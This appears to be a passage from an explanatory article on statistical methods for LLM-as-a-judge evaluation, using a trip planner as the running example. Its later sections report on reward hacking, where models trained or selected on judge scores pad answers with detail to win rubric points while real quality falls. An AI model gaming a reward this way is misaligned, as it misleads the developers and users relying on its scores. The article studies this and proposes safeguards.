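where q₁ is the sensitivity, q₀ is the specificity, n is the number of plans that only the judge has graded, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of rated plans that people passed and failed. With unlimited judged itineraries, the first term disappears. The other two give a margin of error of about 30 points on either side of 80%. The rater's own verdicts on the same 100 itineraries have a margin of only 8 points, so the developer would do better to ignore this judge.

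In simulations with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and 200 human ratings, the corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw pass rate almost never did. But Lee and colleagues also show that the correction is more precise than human ratings alone only if the judge is accurate enough. Even in the most favourable case, where half the plans are good, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 85% for both. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, another set of chat questions.

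### Reusing ratings for a different planner

The main advantage of the pass-rate correction is that old ratings can remain useful when the share of good plans changes. If a new planner produces far more relaxed itineraries, the old planner's average rating cannot be used to estimate the new planner's. The correction still works if the judge's pass rates for relaxed itineraries and for rushed ones have each stayed the same.

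That condition can fail badly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but with Mistral Large as the judge and one rated sample for both models, the correction put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. The formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The Venice judge's 0.19 is between the two.

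On mathematics questions, there was no clear difference in how well the judge rated the two models, and their true accuracies were 0.3 points apart. The correction still put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Rating a separate sample for each model removed this false certainty, but the interval for biology then ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

The same could happen with trip planners. If one planner labels every schedule "leisurely" and the label sways the judge, the judge will pass more of that planner's rushed itineraries. A correction based on another planner's work would then count some of them as relaxed. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and whether the models shared a rated sample. If these figures look bad, the developer should make a weaker claim rather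 than look for the most favorable estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a more flexible method that includes the judge's error rates in the estimate and can let them vary between groups of outputs.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids dividing by a small number. People rate a random sample of the plans, the judge grades all of them, and the estimate is

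(judge's mean on many plans) + (mean of human rating minus judge's rating on the rated plans).

The judge's bias appears in both parts of the estimate with opposite signs, so it cancels on average. Suppose the judge passes 93% of a large batch of itineraries. In a random sample of 100 from that batch, the judge passes 90 and the rater passes 80, so the estimate for the whole batch is 93% − (90% − 80%) = 83%.

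The pass-rate correction turned the same 93% into 96%. The methods differ in how they treat the gap between the judge's pass rates, which were 90% for the rated itineraries and 93% for the whole batch. If the rated itineraries are a random sample of the batch, chance would typically produce a three-point gap, and 83% is the more sensible figure. If the batch comes from a different planner, 96% would be right as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same.

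A poor judge can still add more noise than it removes, so a better version gives it a weight λ:

(human mean on the rated plans) + λ × (judge's mean on many plans − judge's mean on the rated plans).

With λ = 1 this is the same estimate as before, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. If the number of judged plans is unlimited and people have rated n of them, the variance is

(σ_H² − 2λc + λ²σ_J²) / n,

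where σ_H² and σ_J² are the variances of the human and judge ratings and c is their covariance, which is positive when the two tend to rise and fall together. The best weight is λ = c/σ_J². Substituting it gives

σ_H²(1 − ρ²) / n,

where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge ratings. Human ratings alone have a variance of σ_H²/n, so the judge saves a share ρ² of the ratings. A correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of them and a correlation of 0.7 saves about half. The developer doesn't need an enormous batch to benefit. With ten judged plans for every rated one, the judge still provides about 91% of the maximum reduction in variance.

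For the Venice judge, ρ is only 0.25, so it saves about 6% of the human ratings needed to estimate an average. The judge of German law exams had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' average marks, which would save 58%. On solutions written entirely by language models, the correlation was 0.64 and the saving would be 41%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give variance formulas for all of these methods. With the Venice judge and unlimited judged itineraries, their formulas imply that a developer would need the following numbers of human ratings for the same precision:

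| Method | Human ratings needed |
|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | 100 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 119 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 94 |
| Pass-rate correction | 1,500 |

The pass-rate correction does so badly because it uses the ratings only to estimate the judge's error rates. It leaves out the most direct evidence in the sample, that the rater passed 80 of the 100 itineraries. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the pass-rate correction in large samples, and that for pass/fail ratings no method can improve on prediction-powered inference with the best weight.

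The method needs a new human-rated sample for each planner, and it can still be wrong. In Fiedler's biology test, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 13 to 15 points, when the actual lead was 4.8.

### A limit on the savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that in some circumstances no judge can save more than half of the human ratings. Let A be the share of plans on which the judge and the human agree, and b the share that the human passes. If

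0.5 ≤ A ≤ b,

then ρ² is at most 0.5. The theorem covers pass/fail verdicts and a random sample of rated plans. It applies to every method that is right on average and uses only the two sets of verdicts, without modelling what each plan contains.

The limit arises because the judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are bad plans. Suppose 20 of 100 itineraries are rushed and the judge is wrong about 20. The most useful judge with that many mistakes would catch all 20 rushed itineraries and wrongly fail 20 relaxed ones, so half of its fail verdicts would be wrong. It would save 37.5% of the human ratings. The Venice judge is also wrong about 20, but most of its mistakes are rushed itineraries that it passed, so it saves few ratings.

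Dorner and colleagues had in mind a judge that grades a model at least as capable as itself. In a task with two possible answers, A is the judge's accuracy and b is the accuracy of the model it grades, so the condition means that the judge is no more accurate than the model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four times the value of the human ratings.

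With preferences, b is the share of plans that raters accept, so a judge that passed every plan without reading it would agree with them on exactly that share. The limit applies to any judge whose agreement with raters is at least 50% but no higher than b. A judge is quite likely to fall in this range when the planner is good. If raters accept 95% of a planner's itineraries, the limit applies to a judge with 90% agreement. The same reasoning covers a planner whose plans nearly all fail, because swapping the labels "pass" and "fail" leaves the correlation unchanged.

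The condition usually doesn't hold when a developer compares two evenly matched planners. Each wins about half the time, so b is about 0.5 and any judge better than chance has an A above b. But the saving can still be small. If the judge's mistakes favour neither planner, ρ = 2A − 1. The best plain judge in *TripScore* chose the experts' itinerary 60% of the time, which gives a correlation of 0.2 and a saving of 4%. An agreement of 85%, which GPT-4 reached on untied MT-Bench comparisons, would give a saving of 49%.

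Dorner and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts nearly doubled the value of the human ratings for some models but did not fully double it for any. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its yes/no verdicts increased the gains, but they stayed below two for the strongest models.

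Disagreement among raters also limits how many human ratings a judge can save. With ratings as inconsistent as the law students', even a perfect judge would save only about 9% of them.

### Accepting some verdicts and passing on the rest

A corrected average doesn't show which itineraries the judge got wrong. To look for those errors, a developer can use selective judging, which accepts a verdict only when the judge seems confident enough and sends the other cases to a person.

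Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, use human ratings to choose the confidence threshold. Their guarantee has the form

P(judge agrees with the human majority, given that the system accepts the verdict) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the error rate the developer will tolerate. The procedure begins with a very high threshold and lowers it in steps. At each step it counts how often the judge disagreed with people on the accepted part of the rated sample, and calculates an upper confidence limit for the true error rate. It stops before that limit exceeds α. With α at 10% and a confidence level of 90%, a group of 100 accepted verdicts may include at most five disagreements.

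The system measures confidence by showing the judge a few preferences from each of several annotators and asking it to answer as each of them would. If the simulated annotators disagree, confidence is low. When a cheap judge's confidence is too low, the system tries a stronger judge before declining to give a verdict. On chat comparisons with a target of 80% agreement with people, the system accepted a verdict in 79% of cases, and the two cheaper models supplied 88% of those verdicts. GPT-4 alone agreed with people 78% of the time.

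The threshold has to come from human ratings because judges are overconfident. When Jung and colleagues accepted GPT-4's verdict whenever the model assigned it a probability of at least 90%, they reached the 90% target on summaries in only 42% of 1,000 random splits of the data. With the calibrated thresholds, they reached it in 91% of splits.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, use a simpler measure that also deals with position bias. The judge compares two plans in both orders, and the system averages the probabilities it gives to the same plan. If the judge gives the early Venice draft a 90% chance of being better when it comes first but 30% when it comes second, the average is 60%, which is too close to even to trust. The system then picks the most permissive threshold at which the accepted part of the rated sample satisfies

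disagreements ≤ α × (accepted verdicts) − 1.

With α at 10%, this rule allows nine disagreements in 100 accepted verdicts, compared with five in *Trust or Escalate*. Its guarantee is weaker, because it keeps the error rate within 10% only on average over all the samples a developer might have drawn, while the stricter rule gives 90% confidence in the threshold from the developer's actual sample.

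The methods left the following shares of cases to humans:

| Method | Tolerated error rate | Test | Left to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trust or Escalate* | 10% | Summaries | 44% |
| *Trust or Escalate* | 15% | Chatbot Arena | 37% |
| *Trust or Escalate* | 20% | Chatbot Arena | 21% |
| *SCOPE*, four judges | 10% | MT-Bench | 46–75% |
| *SCOPE*, four judges | 10% | Chatbot Arena | 42–57% |
| *SCOPE*, four judges | 10% | RewardBench | 2–41% |

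A stricter error limit can leave almost all comparisons to people. When Badshah and colleagues limited errors to 5% on MT-Bench, Llama 3.1 70B decided 7% of the comparisons and Qwen2.5 7B decided 2%. Stronger, newer models might not do much better on that benchmark, since Gemini 3.1 Pro agrees with people there about as often as GPT-4 did in 2023.

Pairs of workable itineraries would probably need even more human attention. Suppose a judge is right on 60% of pairs overall, and would be right at least half the time on the pairs it leaves to a person. To be right on 90% of the pairs it decides, it could decide at most a quarter of all pairs, because 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6. The parent or a travel agent would have to decide the rest.

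Both guarantees assume that new plans resemble the rated ones, as they would if the developer drew both at random from the same pool. Jung and colleagues tested one departure from this assumption by setting the threshold on answers from some chat models and applying it to answers from others. The method still met its target more than 90% of the time, but this was a fairly mild change because the questions came from the same website. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* points out that the procedure in *Trust or Escalate* also relies on disagreement becoming rarer as confidence rises. This may not be true in practice, so the paper trains a separate model to estimate confidence.

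Even when these assumptions hold, the guarantee applies only to the accepted verdicts as a group. A judge could misjudge every plan for a family with a pushchair and still meet a 10% error target if such families were rare. The accepted verdicts alone are also a poor measure of a planner's overall quality, since the judge may abstain more often on one planner's work than on another's. To calculate an average score, a developer would also need to include the human decisions on the plans where the judge abstained.

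For star ratings, *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* describes a related method that replaces the judge's single rating with a set of plausible ratings. On average, the set contains the human rating at least as often as the developer specifies. If the set for a plan runs from two to five stars, a person should review the plan.

### Choosing which plans people should rate

A judge can be unsure because it doesn't know what people think of a plan, or because it knows that they disagree. More ratings help with ignorance but don't make a real disagreement go away. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates the two:

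total uncertainty = expected disagreement among raters + the judge's ignorance of their views.

The method counts the judge's prediction as a certain number of human ratings and combines it with the real ones. Suppose the judge predicts that half of raters will find a Venice draft relaxed, and this prediction counts as five ratings. Ten people then rate the draft, and five of them call it relaxed. The best estimate is still 50%, but its standard deviation has fallen from about 20 points to about 12, because the evidence has grown from the equivalent of five ratings to 15. Another rater would add little, although a system based only on total uncertainty would keep requesting ratings because the estimate is still 50%.

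Lail tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labeled by 100 annotators for whether one sentence followed from the other. When the budget covered new labels for a tenth of the pairs, choosing them by the judge's epistemic uncertainty removed 83% more error than choosing them by total uncertainty. It had no advantage at smaller budgets.

The judge's stated confidence did not help find its mistakes. In a separate test with 500 loaded dice, the judge had to predict the results of 100 rolls from a written description. Its average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information, but only 15 when the description was detailed and the judge's predictions were almost perfect.

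On the sentence pairs, the much simpler rule of sending people the items with the fewest labels so far did about as well as Lail's method. The judge was about equally reliable on all the pairs, so they differed in little besides the number of labels they already had. Lail's method might do better on travel plans if the judge is more reliable on plans for Venice than on plans for a small island, but nobody has tested that. Until someone does, a developer can start with the plans that have the fewest ratings.

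## What happens when plans are selected or trained on the judge's score

Most of the agreement figures so far come from plans that weren't selected for their scores. If a planner drafts 16 Venice itineraries and shows the family only the one with the highest score, that draft probably has real merits, but it is also more likely than the others to be one that the judge overrated. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to be more than the item is worth.

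### Picking the best of several drafts

Suppose the drafts' true quality and their scores are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and they are linearly related) with correlation r. A draft whose score is z standard deviations above average then has a quality that is, on average, rz standard deviations above average. If mₙ is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution, picking the highest-scoring of n drafts improves on a random draft by

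gain = r × mₙ.

The table gives the gain in standard deviations of quality:

| Drafts | Perfect judge | r = 0.8 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.41 | 0.53 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 1.66 | 0.62 |

In this model, a judge with r = 0.3 picks the better of two random drafts about 60% of the time, roughly the same as the best plain judge in *TripScore*. Using this judge to choose from 16 drafts improves quality slightly less than using a perfect judge to choose from two. A parent who can reliably tell which of two drafts suits the family would therefore do as well by reading just two. The score of the draft picked from 16 also overstates its quality, since the score is 1.77 standard deviations above average while the quality is only 0.53 above average.

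The r in this formula is the correlation among drafts for the same request. A developer who pools ratings from many requests can get a much higher correlation, because the judge and the raters may both rate plans for August lower than plans for November. That doesn't help anyone choose between two August plans. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the difference on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four answers each. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect choice would have. The formula predicts 27%, and ties probably explain part of the shortfall, because GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs.

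On a sample of 500 prompts, judges achieved from 19% (Llama 3.3 70B) to 69% (GPT-5.2) of the possible improvement. The reference scores came with the dataset and are only a proxy for quality. A pilot with 24 prompts was closer to a planner writing several drafts, because all the answers to a prompt came from one model. The judge achieved only 2% of the possible improvement there, even though its overall correlation was 0.70. That 2% is very uncertain with so few prompts, but it is a good reason to test a judge on drafts from the planner it will be used with.

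Comparing answers directly may help. GPT-5 achieved 61% of the possible improvement when it compared two answers side by side, but only 21% when it scored the answers in the same pairs separately. In a stricter test with four answers and a limited budget, however, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer.

### A bias towards detail

In the normal model, more drafts always help, even with a poor judge. They can stop helping if the judge's worst mistakes are among its highest scores. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Picking the highest score favours drafts in which any of the three is large.

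Suppose a judge has a correlation of 0.8 with quality on ordinary drafts for Venice. One draft in 20, however, plans every quarter of an hour. The family would find such a draft worse than average by one standard deviation, but the judge always gives it the top score because it is so detailed. The results depend on how many drafts the planner writes:

| Drafts | Chance that an overplanned draft wins | Average quality of the winner |
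|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | −0.05 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.31 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.49 |
| 8 | 34% | 0.42 |
| 16 | 56% | 0.06 |
| 32 | 81% | −0.49 |

The last column is in standard deviations above or below an average ordinary draft. With 16 drafts, nearly all the benefit of choosing by the judge's score has disappeared, and with 32 the family would be better off with a draft picked at random. The developer might not expect this, because only about two drafts in a random validation sample of 40 would be overplanned, and the judge's agreement with people could still look good.

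Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the expected quality of the draft the judge scores highest changes direction at most once as the number of drafts grows. If quality rises and then falls, there is a single best number of drafts, which a developer can estimate from a sample of drafts that have both judge scores and trustworthy ratings.

Researchers knew this pattern from reward models, which learn from preferences to give an answer a numerical score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed it in a 2023 study of what they called overoptimization. Khalaf and colleagues used a similar design, training small reward models on the preferences of a larger one and treating the larger one's scores as the truth. In some runs, the larger model's score for the chosen answer rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew. Both studies reflect an older idea called Goodhart's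 law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it.

### Revising until the judge is satisfied

Repeated revision also selects for the judge's approval, since the planner keeps changing the itinerary until the judge stops objecting. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether revision works better than simpler methods. A model revised its answer up to nine times in response to a judge's criticism, and the judge then picked the best version. The study compared this version with the better of two alternatives, the model's default answer and the judge's pick from ten separate answers. Revision did worse on average with all six judges, reaching 94% to 99.6% of the better alternative's performance.

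The comparison is slightly harsh, because it uses whichever alternative did better in each test. The tasks were mathematics, coding and following instructions, and the judges were fairly small models by today's standards. Still, a developer with ten calls to the planner should compare ten separate drafts with one draft revised nine times.

Checking each revision before accepting it may help. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), a model that kept revising answers without a check made them longer but not consistently better. Results improved when a judge compared each revision with the previous version and the process stopped once revisions no longer helped.

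Rule-based criticism can also raise scores. In *TripScore*, up to three rounds of it raised GPT-5.4's average score from 1.81 to 3.13 on requests that users typed themselves, while planning time grew from 28 seconds to 107. Some of the increase was to be expected, because the criticism and part of the score came from the same rules. The experts did not compare the revised plans with the originals.

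### Training on the judge's score

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each request, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This amounts to picking the best of several drafts thousands of times, where each choice affects later drafts.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked this process in a model trained to answer medical and science questions. One judge scored the answers against a rubric, and its scores served as the reward. Every 25 training steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored answers against the same rubrics. The panel stood in for human raters, and its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders usually agree with one another.

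With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. The researchers also looked at the rubric items that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied at each check. On medical questions, the share that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

A more accurate judge solved only part of the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, so adding material could earn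 many points and lose few.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found an even larger gap. Training on medical rubrics raised a small model's score on that kind of rubric from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, written by physicians and also marked by a model, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers became four times as long, but cutting their length by 42% did not restore the score. The researchers mainly blame the weighted sum, which lets an answer make up for missing the most important advice by earning easier points. When they grouped the same criteria so that an answer earned points only if it met every criterion in a group, they recovered about a third of the loss. A rubric for a Venice plan that adds up points could similarly let restaurant tips make up for a missing rest break.

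The damage depended on the subject. Two judges given no rubric preferred the untrained model's answers in 66% and 94% of medical comparisons, but in only 24% and 45% of dialogue comparisons and under 2% of writing comparisons. On science questions, one judge almost always preferred the trained model and the other usually preferred the untrained one. Itineraries resemble both writing and medical advice in some ways, so it's unclear from these results how the same training would affect a trip planner.

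The closest evidence comes from Goel and colleagues, who trained a model to write research plans. The training judge's score kept rising, but Claude Sonnet 4's assessment began to diverge from it after about 120 training steps, and later plans contained more superfluous detail. The researchers kept the version from step 100. Experts preferred its plans overall for 70% of goals, but only 36% of the time on feasibility, which included avoiding unnecessary steps. A similar change in a trip planner could make its itineraries more thorough but less relaxing.

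### Training a trip planner on rules alone

*TripScore* left the language model's ratings out of training and used only its evaluator's rules, partly to prevent the planner from exploiting the judge and partly to save time. The smaller model, Qwen3-14B, first learned to imitate GPT-5.4's feasible plans. During reinforcement learning, it then wrote eight plans per request, which the rules scored.

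The table shows how often experts preferred GPT-5.4's plan when both plans were feasible:

| Version of Qwen3-14B | Listed preferences | Typed requests |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 70% | 79% |
| After imitation | 55% | 61% |
| After imitation and reinforcement learning | 48% | 51% |

About two-thirds of the improvement came from imitation, before the planner received any reward. The rest is evidence that training on rules can improve plans in ways experts notice, but the evidence is limited because the researchers trained each version only once.

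In a live test with about 540,000 itineraries, users accepted 16.1% of the new planner's plans, compared with 7.35% for the commercial model it replaced. This is more convincing than a judge's score because these users were planning their own trips. However, the test compared two complete systems, and the researchers don't name the older model, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from training on rules.

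Rules also miss much of what people type. They can score a plan on sensible hours and short distances, but not on whether it follows an unusual wish such as a Harry Potter trail. This is why, for typed requests, the rule-only ranking of planning systems was unrelated to the full ranking (a tau of −0.07). Removing only the language model's rating of how well a plan fulfilled the request had almost the same effect (a tau of 0.01).

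The planner trained on rules nevertheless performed about as well as GPT-5.4 on typed requests. On feasible plans, it scored slightly higher by the rules and slightly lower by the language model's ratings. One possible explanation is that it had already learned to follow requests through imitation, and that training on the rules then improved its timetables without undoing this. The same approach might work less well for another developer, because rules are imperfect measures too. *TripScore*'s general rule for schedule density gives full marks to any day with four to ten hours of activities, so a planner trained on that rule alone would earn no extra reward for choosing gentler days within that range.

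### Safeguards

A feasibility gate is as useful in training as in ranking because it prevents plans that break a hard constraint from earning points for quality. But it also leaves the judge fewer drafts to choose from. If a third of 16 drafts pass, about five remain, and with r = 0.3 the expected gain falls from 0.53 to about 0.35 standard deviations. The gate also doesn't screen out feasible drafts that schedule every quarter of an hour.

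A separate judge can help detect when training has started to go wrong. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the model every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A constant bias in either judge shifts all of that judge's scores equally, so it can't make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise. When the two sets of scores diverge, the developer can stop training and go back to an earlier version, as Goel and colleagues did. But if both judges overrate detail, both may give rising scores while the plans get worse. Using a judge from another family reduces this risk. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the training judge's own family showed a smaller loss than the outside judge did.

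Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers dropped when the rubric was removed. In every main run, this drop was smallest within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. When the weaker judge was used for training, its own score gave no such warning because it kept rising almost to the end.

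Developers also need new human ratings of the plans that the system selects. In the Venice example with 16 drafts, about 22 of 40 winning drafts would be overplanned, compared with about two of 40 random drafts. Raters would quickly notice the problem, and the developer could reduce the number of drafts or correct the judge. After either change, people need to rate a new set of winners, because the planner will select different plans.
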